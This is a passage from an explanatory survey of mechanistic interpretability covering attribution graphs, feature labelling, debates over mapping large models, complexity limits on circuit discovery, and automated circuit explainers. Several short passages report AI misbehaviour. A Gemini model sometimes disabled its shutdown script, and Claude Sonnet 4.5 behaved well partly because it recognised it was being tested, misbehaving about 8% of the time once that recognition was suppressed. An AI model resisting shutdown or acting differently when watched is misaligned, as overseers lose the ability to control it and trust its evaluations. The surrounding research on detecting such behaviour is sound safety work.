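Anthropic's viewer deals with this by showing a node's strongest connections and the texts that activate it only when a researcher clicks on the node. The researcher then copies the interesting nodes into a smaller diagram. The team released a simplified version of the code. The internal version has a grid of movable panels that can show thousands of features, and the team suggests that other researchers may want to rebuild some of the tools it left out. Researchers have also built viewers for attention heads, which are harder to display than neurons because a head acts across the whole text.

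A better viewer makes it faster to find a path, but a person still has to understand what is on it. Published diagrams are simpler than the working graph. Ameisen and colleagues say they deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is a maths problem, and did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain. The scores in the table therefore apply to the working graph, and the published diagrams show less of the computation.

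### Labelling and grouping features

To label a feature, a researcher reads passages of text that activate it and looks at which tokens it promotes. This is easy for features near the input that respond to one word, and for features near the output that promote one word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take longer to label. The researcher may also have to look at what they connect to, and interpreting those connections depends on the labels of other features.

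Labels can be wrong even on simple tasks. Addition allows an unusually strict check, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. Misled by the text that followed, they thought one feature represented a total ending in 5, but it was active when the model was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect the problem to be worse for something like refusals, which have dozens of shades of meaning and no complete list of cases to check.

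Another difficulty is that features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. The team wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word fits. Broad features can also have gaps. For example, a feature for American cities might omit New York and Los Angeles because narrower features represent them instead.

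Larger transcoders leave less of the computation in error nodes, but their features are narrower, so a bigger training budget will not remove both obstacles. Transcoders that combine broad and narrow features might, but in 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still listed that idea as a question for future work.

For now, researchers deal with narrow features by grouping them into "supernodes". In the acronym graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. The researchers treat them as one because only the initial D matters here and all three strengthen the same later features. On another prompt, the differences between them might matter. In a prompt about sport, the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, because features are grouped by what they do on that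 prompt.

The team describes the grouping as labour-intensive and somewhat subjective, and researchers have to redo it for each graph. It also makes graphs hard to compare. The same concept may involve different features on two prompts, so a person has to decide whether two groups with similar labels are the same thing.

### Testing the graph by intervention

The graph describes the corrected copy, so researchers test whether the original model works the same way by changing features in the original and observing the effects. For the acronym, they reversed each group of features in turn by multiplying its activation by −1. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features that promote "DA" as the first two letters, as expected from the graph.

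These experiments also take judgement. A cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, so the researcher has to choose where to apply the change. Applying it at every layer in turn could count the same effect more than once. The researcher also has to choose how strong to make the change. Reversing the features for an A in second position barely changed the answer at a strength of −1, and the effect appeared only at −5. The team thinks such large changes are often necessary because the features capture only part of the real mechanism, and other parts of the model keep working as before.

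Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is almost guaranteed, because with attention fixed, a direct arrow between two features comes from nearly the same calculation as the experiment that tests it. Checking whether the change carries on to features further along the path is more informative. The team also generally tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for checking that a mechanism exists, but it tends to overstate the mechanism's strength.

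To measure how accuracy falls with distance, the team made the same changes in the copy and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with every further layer. A researcher tracing a long path from the prompt to the answer therefore has to test it in several places.

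### Tracing through attention

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, its graphs do not explain them. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. On the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows arrows from "Sally" to the answer but nothing about the matching "Aunt". Earlier methods could explain this case, and the team concedes that theirs might be a step backwards here.

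The difficulty is partly one of numbers. An attention head calculates a query from one position and a key from another, and the match between the two sets how much attention one position pays to the other. If each position is a weighted sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *αᵢ* *βⱼ* *mᵢⱼ*

Here *αᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* at the first position, *βⱼ* is that of feature *j* at the second, and *mᵢⱼ* is how strongly the head matches the two. With 100 active features at each position, one head and one pair of positions give 10,000 feature pairs to consider. The pattern may also be spread across several heads, so that no single head shows all of it.

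*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months after the original method, describes a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. In principle, this fixes the original method's most serious omission. But when the replication report appeared in August 2025, nobody had reproduced the extension on an openly available model.

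Work in 2026 has tried to reduce the number of pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a method for splitting the space in which queries and keys are compared into a few readable parts. A head attends strongly when a query and a key line up within one of these parts. In large language models, the method found parts for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model keeps track of which items belong together. The paper still starts from the premise that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, so the 2025 work evidently did not solve that problem.

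Standard graphs also omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the features for declining to answer were inactive. The team found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". That works if the researcher already has an idea of what is missing, but there is no general method for finding the features that matter among tens of millions of inactive ones.

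Gaps like these probably help explain the Anthropic team's success rate of about one prompt in four. They can also make the work take longer, because an expert may read and label much of a graph before discovering that the important step is missing.

### From one prompt to a general rule

Each graph explains one answer. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that estimates the rough size of the total and another that works out its last digit from 6 and 9, which together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, but the model answered 91. So the graph describes the main paths well, but its account of the details is incomplete.

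To find the rule behind all such sums, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the part of the weights between features that stays the same on every prompt. This worked well for addition, where they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums and most of the remaining connections made sense. Elsewhere, they found many strong weights that have no effect in practice because the features they connect are never active together. Researchers can filter these out by checking which features are active together, but the filter also removes cases in which one feature always prevents another from becoming active, and those may be the cases a safety researcher wants to find.

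The choice of features can also distort the rule. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence from other researchers that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show a collection of lookup tables. Transcoders are trained to copy activations accurately, and nothing in that training preserves the activations' geometric arrangement.

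The replication report suggests merging graphs from many prompts to recover general rules, and lists automatic merging as future work. It also leaves open whether graphs can cover thousands of tokens. Until someone solves both problems, people will still have to compare prompts themselves.

### What other laboratories reproduced

The August 2025 report is the best evidence that circuit tracing works outside Anthropic, which invented it. On Gemma 2 2B, the replicating teams found much the same structure for the Dallas question as Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features that track where a clause ends. The model uses them when continuing an ambiguous fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file", and intervening on them changed the continuation.

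In the replications, models seem to find a rhyme for "bent" by combining features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a dedicated feature for the rhyme. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues could not tell whether the models really combine several features this way or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several. They also wrote that the findings on small models were often less exciting than those on Haiku, and that work on larger models was still under way.

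The most practical result was a set of shared tools. Participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic wrote an open-source library called Circuit Tracer, which by August 2025 supported three small models, the largest with about four billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library. The collaborators also published trained transcoders, so a researcher studying one of these models can skip the most demanding step, training a transcoder, and start with a graph. Anyone working on a different model still has to train one first or use a cruder substitute.

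The substitutes may be good enough for many purposes. In the replicators' tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally gave the best results, but the simpler layer-by-layer kind was not dramatically worse. Training the copy to match the original's final predictions brought the predictions closer, but the share of influence that researchers could trace back to the prompt fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

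In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed two of the original limits: transcoders only approximate the MLP layers, and someone has to prune, cluster or otherwise condense a graph before people can understand it. Shared tools have cut the time needed to produce a first graph far more than the time needed to understand one.

Nobody has measured that second saving properly. The replication report proposes testing it directly by timing how long researchers take, with different tools, to get from first noticing a new behaviour to confirming a correct explanation of it. No results from such a test have surfaced.

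## The view that complete maps of large models will stay out of reach

Sceptics think large models contain too many small, entangled mechanisms for anyone to map completely, and some of them want the field to put much less effort into trying. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more optimistic about interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In April 2025 he bet that it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, a goal he called an "MRI for AI". Anthropic also set a target for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

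### Amodei's forecast and where it stands

Amodei imagines a check-up for models that would probably catch a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards). Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again. He warns against training directly on the scan's readings, because the scan would then no longer be an independent check.

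He had some grounds for optimism. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team planted a flaw in a model, and several of the other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But by his own estimates, much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the company had found 3% at most. He also expected a model to contain millions of circuits, and researchers had traced only a small number by hand. At three hours each, a million circuits would take one person about 1,500 working years. The forecast therefore depends on automation, which he said Anthropic was working on.

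As of October 2026, the 2027 target is at least a few months away, and the five-to-ten-year window does not open until April 2030. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, one of the tools Anthropic used to test its model Claude Mythos was a probe for the concept of being in a test. Anthropic used it to estimate that the model recognised tests 8 to 17% of the time. The probe looks for a single concept that researchers had thought to check, whereas the 2027 target covers most of the problems a model might have.

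Amodei's forecast about diagnosis could be right even if nobody ever completes a map of a large model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that a hospital MRI detects blood flow and cannot trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. But elsewhere in his essay, Amodei describes an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, which is the ambition the sceptics attack.

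The argument for this view has three premises: a model's behaviour depends on a very large number of small mechanisms, a partial map leaves out mechanisms that may matter, and finding circuits is computationally hard in the worst case. Different people defend each premise, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Too many small mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and has criticised mechanistic interpretability for years. He and Hiscott class large models as complex systems, like the weather, living cells and human minds, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists who study such systems usually start from large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following every molecule in the air. Some decisions may also have no explanation short enough to state. A driver may be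 unable to give a useful explanation for choosing one parking space over the next, because the choice depended on dozens of slight influences.

In their sharpest argument, Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the size of an advanced model with the size of an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while the explanation takes up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, so it would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. If so short an explanation captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same thing. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point. He said that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians in images, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

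This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but a weaker one against a very long map that people consult a page at a time, like an atlas. The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas fits in a paragraph because it leaves out nearly everything else the model can do. Some of a model's size probably comes from stored facts, and a short description such as "these features look up state capitals" can cover a long list of them. It is harder to know whether such descriptions still hold on unusual inputs.

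Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford, gives a more general reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. He observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. He grants that current approaches may not deliver the insight researchers need, and takes this as a reason to look for better ones.

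However, biologists have learned enough to treat many diseases without a full account of any animal's cells, so their record mainly supports seeking partial understanding rather than a complete map. Hendrycks and Hiscott would accept some of this argument. They want researchers to work from the top down through representation engineering, which means reading and altering patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that studying single components reveals little. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he has a stake in the debate, as Amodei does on the other side.

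### What a partial map leaves out

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that when a map covers most of a model's behaviour, the part it leaves out is often the part that matters for safety. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and a summary drops those cases first. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people looking for an explanation tend to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

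For example, the circuit-tracing graph for the scrambled request for password-stealing software lacked the part an investigator would have wanted most, the part that triggered the refusal.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record:

- In a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
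- In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to respond to one clear pattern. On a different set of texts, it responded to other kinds of sentence.
- The components that Google DeepMind's team identified in Chinchilla performed worse when the team slightly changed the format of the multiple-choice questions. (Hendrycks and Hiscott say the analysis took months, which makes them one of the second-hand sources for that figure.)

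They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that planners should assume the approach will fail. The list supports caution more than that conclusion. Saliency maps concern the input, so they provide little evidence about whether researchers can map circuits. The essay also leaves out the circuit tracing results that had encouraged Amodei a few weeks earlier.

Potts disputes the claim about returns with two examples, neither of which needed a complete map. In 2013, two researchers used a method for visualising what a network responds to to design an image classifier that beat the best at the time. Later, the discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that complete "Aunt" with "Sally" if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text, led to better versions of state space models, a rival design to the transformer.

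Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer and that he has no success story to offer. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would still invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to eventually stop working.

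### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and his change of mind is especially significant because he spent years on the ambitious version of the project. In March 2025, the company deprioritised research on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott described the decision more broadly, as deprioritising mechanistic interpretability.

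In December 2025, Nanda (2025) announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. One reason was disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including the team's own. Another was that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. Models had also become capable enough that researchers could use them to study safety questions that had been hypothetical.

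The team now starts with a task that has a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and tries the simplest method first. That might be rewording the prompt, reading the reasoning the model writes out, training a probe, or steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern of activations while the model runs. The team develops more complicated methods only when these fail. It spent much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced activations, but later decided that this revealed little about whether they were useful.

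One of the team's investigations was so far from circuit mapping that the researchers never had to look at an activation. A Gemini model was solving maths problems on a computer and had been warned that the computer would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When they added a line saying that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

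Nanda's other main example does use the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a pattern associated with recognising tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They learned that the model had behaved well partly because it could tell it was being tested, without knowing how it recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue that simple steering can work better than more complex methods.

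Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used the words "probably dead" to summarise Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision. In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and argued for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. According to the December announcement, ambitious reverse engineering might still succeed with more time and investment, and the announcement did not include a call to stop it.

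His decision is therefore weaker evidence against complete maps than it first appears. The team thinks very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, so it would choose quick, partial methods even if a full map were achievable by 2040. Gao, at OpenAI, reviewed much the same evidence and still argues for aiming at full understanding. The change does show that an experienced, well-resourced group stopped expecting complete maps in time to be useful.

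### Which circuit problems are computationally hard

Potts is right that researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network. But this doesn't make questions about the parts easy to answer, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, set out to prove. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network that also makes up a transformer's MLP layers, and asked a yes-or-no question:

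*Given a network, an input and a number u, is there a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output on that input?*

In a second version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Both versions are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The obvious approach is to try every subset of neurons. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰, and a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years.

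The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into a circuit problem. Take a crowd in which some people know each other, and ask whether it contains *k* people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a circuit of a particular size exactly when the crowd contains such a group:

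size = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2

For a group of four, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. A program that could always find the smallest circuit quickly could therefore find groups of mutual acquaintances quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The network in the proof has only four layers, so the difficulty remains even in shallow networks.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions that researchers ask about circuits. In the table, "fast" means the time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

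| What the researcher wants to find | On known inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| At most *u* neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-hard | Harder still |
| At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| At most *k* neurons that transfer a behaviour when patched | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| At most *k* neurons that overlap with every circuit for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
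| A circuit of any size with no surplus parts | Unknown | Unknown |
| A circuit of any size, and one neuron it cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |

The difference between the two columns matters for safety. For a known input, researchers can translate the search for a small sufficient circuit into a standard logic puzzle and run a solving program on it. These programs often work well, though they can get stuck, as the student with Jane Street's puzzle network found. Under the usual assumptions, the search for a circuit that is sufficient for every possible input can't be translated this way efficiently. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can pass its tests on a set of examples and then fail on others.

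The fast search for a circuit and one neuron it needs works roughly by putting the neurons in a line and switching them off from one end. The network gives the right output with every neuron on but not with every neuron off, so at some point switching off one more neuron breaks the behaviour. By repeatedly halving the range, a program can find such a point in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. The neurons still on just before that neuron is switched off form the circuit, which works but may include many unnecessary neurons.

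Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, the program that deletes connections one at a time, is suited to finding this looser kind of circuit. This would explain why its circuits sometimes contain parts they don't need and why its results vary so much with the settings.

### What "even approximately" means

Adolfi and colleagues found that the search for the smallest sufficient circuit stays hard even if researchers settle for one that is nearly the smallest. They considered five ways of relaxing the problem, and it stays hard under all of them.

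Two of these guarantees concern the size of the circuit. The first is that the circuit is never more than a fixed number of neurons, say 20, larger than the smallest possible one, however big the network. The second is that the circuit's size is within whatever percentage of the smallest size the researcher chooses, though 1% would take longer than 10%. The theorems show that no method that is fast on every network can offer either guarantee. Ruling out the second does not by itself rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

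The other three allow occasional failure. The first is always fast but wrong in a small number of cases, the second is always fast and right with high probability, and the third is always right and usually fast. Adolfi and colleagues rule these out too, under assumptions that most computer scientists accept.

Under all five relaxations, a circuit is correct only if its output matches the network's. Published circuits often don't meet that standard. The GPT-2 name circuit failed its creators' hardest tests, but people still learned a great deal from it. Adolfi and colleagues list approximate outputs as a subject for future work, so their theorems don't establish how hard it is to find a roughly correct circuit, which is what most researchers look for.

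### Why trained networks may be easier

A worst-case theorem means that any fast method will fail on some networks, but it does not identify which ones. The proofs use networks whose weights were chosen to encode a hard puzzle. Trained networks might have more regular structure, on which ordinary methods do well. Delivery companies plan good routes every day even though finding the shortest route through many stops is NP-hard.

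Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have such structure, but say the evidence so far suggests they don't. They cite experiments in which different methods found different circuits for the same behaviour, or found circuits that did not reproduce it. Those results fit their theory but could have other causes. Methods disagree partly because they use different units and kinds of patching, and they would still disagree if the search were easy. A more direct test would be to measure how the difficulty of finding circuits in trained language models grows with model size, which nobody seems to have done.

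Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that researchers can get firm guarantees on at least some trained networks. They use a verifier, a program that can prove that no input within a given range breaks a stated condition. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and ask the verifier to prove that for every input *z* in the range:

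‖circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ*

Here *δ* is the largest difference the researcher will tolerate, and the range might be every image within a small distance of a known one. Verifying a circuit this way also partly answers the worry about what a partial map leaves out, since there are no untested exceptions within that range. In the paper's experiments on vision models, tiny changes to the input broke circuits found by testing samples, but the verified circuits held up.

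The guarantees take more computation as researchers ask for smaller circuits. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with six parts whose combined output always equals its second input. One circuit of three parts stops working if any single part is removed, but removing two particular parts together leaves a single part that still works, so testing parts one at a time doesn't show that a circuit is as small as possible. Even making sure that no single part is surplus can take a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of parts, or on the order of a million for a network of 1,000 parts, and each check may be slow. Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on models that verification researchers commonly use, and scaling the method to a large language model would be a separate problem.

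The complexity results apply to any searcher, so AI agents would face the same limits as people. The results cover how hard it is to locate the parts of a circuit, but not how hard it is to explain what those parts do.

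## The view that AI agents will take over the mapping

Programs can locate a circuit, but people still have to explain what its parts do. In much of this work, a researcher repeatedly looks at when a component is active, guesses what it does, changes it, and checks whether the output changes as expected. AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps, can already carry out this kind of process. They are well suited to studying neural networks because an experiment on a network is a short program that an agent can run many times.

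If agents could explain circuits reliably, experts' time would no longer limit how many circuits researchers can map. Amodei's forecast depends on something like this, since he expects a model to contain millions of circuits. The systems published in 2026 each automate part of the work, and those with a reported cost average less than two dollars per circuit. But their explanations are often incomplete or wrong, and the circuits are far smaller than the ones researchers would expect to find in a commercial model.

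### From a pruning script to a learned search

Automation started with localisation. ACDC, the pruning program that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, applies one fixed rule to every connection and does not identify what the connections it keeps do. It also uses nothing from the circuits it has already found when it starts on a new behaviour.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to make the search reusable. Khadka used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward, to train a single policy (a rule for choosing the next action) that prunes GPT-2 small. A variant of attribution patching first ranks the model's 32,000 or so connections, and the policy works on the top 3,000. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, removes all the connections leaving one component, or stops. After each cut, the software runs the model and measures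 faithfulness, *f*. This is 1 if the circuit's predictions match the full model's and 0 if they are no better than with every connection cut. For a circuit with *k* connections and a faithfulness target *τ*, the score is:

score = (1 − *k*/3,000) − 5 × max(0, *τ* − *f*)

The reward for each cut is the change in this score. Cutting from 600 connections to 300 earns 0.1 if faithfulness stays on target. If the same cut leaves faithfulness 0.05 below the target, the penalty of 0.25 outweighs the gain.

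Khadka trained the policy on four versions of each of three familiar tasks: the GPT-2 name task, the war-dates task, and filling in documentation for Python functions. Khadka then froze the policy and ran it on seven new behaviours, such as completing "The Federal Reserve Board (FR" with "B". Earlier researchers had named 44 important components for six of the seven behaviours, and the policy's circuits contained 42 of them. That test is fairly easy to pass, because the circuits kept between 480 and 1,175 connections and GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP layers. But random circuits of the same size failed to reproduce the behaviours, so the policy was choosing useful connections.

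A second comparison is better evidence that the skill transfers. Khadka gave the trained policy a short period of practice on each new behaviour, and gave an untrained policy two and a half times as much. The untrained policy's circuits were still typically 1.65 times as large.

The learned policy is less impressive as a replacement for ACDC. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours compared. For acronyms, it kept 103 connections and the policy kept 445. The policy needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, while ACDC needed about 8,300 on average, with a range of 3,400 to 19,900. But training the policy took about 600,000 runs, so it would have to handle roughly 100 behaviours to make up for those runs. With the extra practice, the policy would need about 40,000 runs per behaviour, more than ACDC needed for any of them. Khadka claims only that a program can learn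 the skill once and reuse it, not that this saves computing overall.

The policy also can't handle circuits with too many connections. Khadka left out induction, the behaviour in the "Aunt Sally" example, because finding a faithful circuit for it would have required about 16,000 candidate connections. A larger circuit also takes more work to explain.

### Finding parts and roles together

ACDC and MechRL treat localisation as a separate step from explanation. Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S3martCirc*, argue that the two belong together, because knowing what a component does helps to decide whether a task needs it. (The paper carries a 2027 conference date but circulated in September 2026.)

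Their method gives every attention head and MLP neuron three probabilities that add up to 1: that it is unimportant, that it passes information along, and that it transforms information. Training alternates between two goals. The first is to keep the model's answers right when the unimportant parts are switched off. The second is to assign roles, by comparing how similar the tokens are to one another before and after a component acts:

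change = ‖Sim(input) − Sim(output)‖ / ‖Sim(input)‖

Sim is a table of the similarities between all pairs of tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, with a similarity of 0.8 in the component's input and 0.2 in its output. The change is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75, which suggests that the component transforms information. If the similarity stays near 0.8, the component is probably just passing information along. The measure is cruder for neurons, because a neuron outputs a single number per token, and rescaling that output to length 1 leaves only its sign.

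Zheng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and two much larger models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. On an acronym task in GPT-2, removing the roughly 60 components it selected cut accuracy by 97.5%, compared with about 55% for the 35 or so components selected by ordinary patching. When the team finished locating components before working out their roles, the drop was only about 4%, which supports their argument for doing both at once.

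However, this measure gives higher scores for more damage, so removing a part that the model needs for all kinds of text would also score well. A comparison with the circuit that people had found by hand is more informative, and the method recovered four of that circuit's eight heads.

The two roles are also far less specific than an explanation. In the GPT-2 name circuit, heads that promote the right name and heads that suppress it both count as transforming information. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up this detail, and that the same component may get different labels on different tasks.

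### Labelling and grouping features

For attribution graphs, the slow work is labelling features and grouping them into supernodes. Researchers have used language models to label features for several years, usually in one attempt based on the texts that activate the feature most. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that tests and revises its labels. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then checks the activations. One feature was first labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. After the tests, the agent relabelled it as informal French.

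A revised label ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are less impressive than they look because the agent could enter up to four revised labels against one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is more persuasive because it shows a specific mistake and its correction.

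Grouping takes longer than labelling a single feature. Giuseppe Birardi spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand before he developed probe prompting, which automates most of that work. A language model suggests concepts that may matter, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and each concept gets a short test sentence. Software then records which features are active on each sentence and groups features that behave alike. A person only has to approve the list of concepts. Neuronpedia's newsletter *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports a completeness score of about 0.83 for the resulting diagrams.

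Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or drop groups. This costs about five cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. Doing it by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

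The method was tested on 100 questions like the Dallas one, which require a middle step such as Texas, and it produced a group for that step in 97 cases. In two of the other three it missed the relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. The labelling model was given the question, so it might have labelled a group "Texas" only because the question implied it. But suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, so the groups contained features that affected the answer.

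Patel and colleagues also compared the automatic groups with 15 graphs that people had annotated. They gave a language model the description of a group and ten features, and asked which feature belonged to the group. The model was right 67% of the time for the human groups and at least 81% for the automatic ones. This test favours the automatic groups, because the method formed them from the same kind of descriptions. A human group can include a feature whose description doesn't seem to fit, like the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan group. In a second test, which used example texts instead of descriptions, both kinds of group scored about the same.

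The method ignores which layer a feature is in, where in the prompt it is active, and which other features it influences. On arithmetic, its groups of features were too broad to capture the structure earlier researchers had found. It is probably most useful for prompts about names and facts, where a feature's description reveals most of what it does.

Cheap labels could also help people choose which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a stronger model pick out ten, and found two of those interesting. In one, the model completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active even though the text had not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already predicting the name of a river. Grouping all 1,000 graphs would cost about $50 at five cents each, while doing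 it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

### An agent that explains components

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) automate more of the loop. Their agent, HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), is given an already located circuit and has to work out what each component does.

To score the agent, the team used circuits whose workings were already known. These came from 84 small transformers that other researchers had made from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. Those researchers had compiled each program into a transformer, then trained a more natural-looking network to do the same task with the same parts, so the original program shows what each part does. The circuits have 163 components in total (120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads). The average circuit has 1.94 components,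 and the largest has ten.

HYVE studies one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component's activations, proposes a hypothesis, and designs an experiment that tests it by changing the component. If the result is negative or ambiguous, it rejects the hypothesis and tries another, up to three per component. If it rejects all three, it keeps the last as a tentative answer. It has up to five attempts to run code at each stage. At the end, it assigns each component one of five roles and describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

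One of the 84 networks computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the sequence c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit has two components, an MLP layer and an attention head. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 running the agent, the analysis of the MLP layer went as follows:

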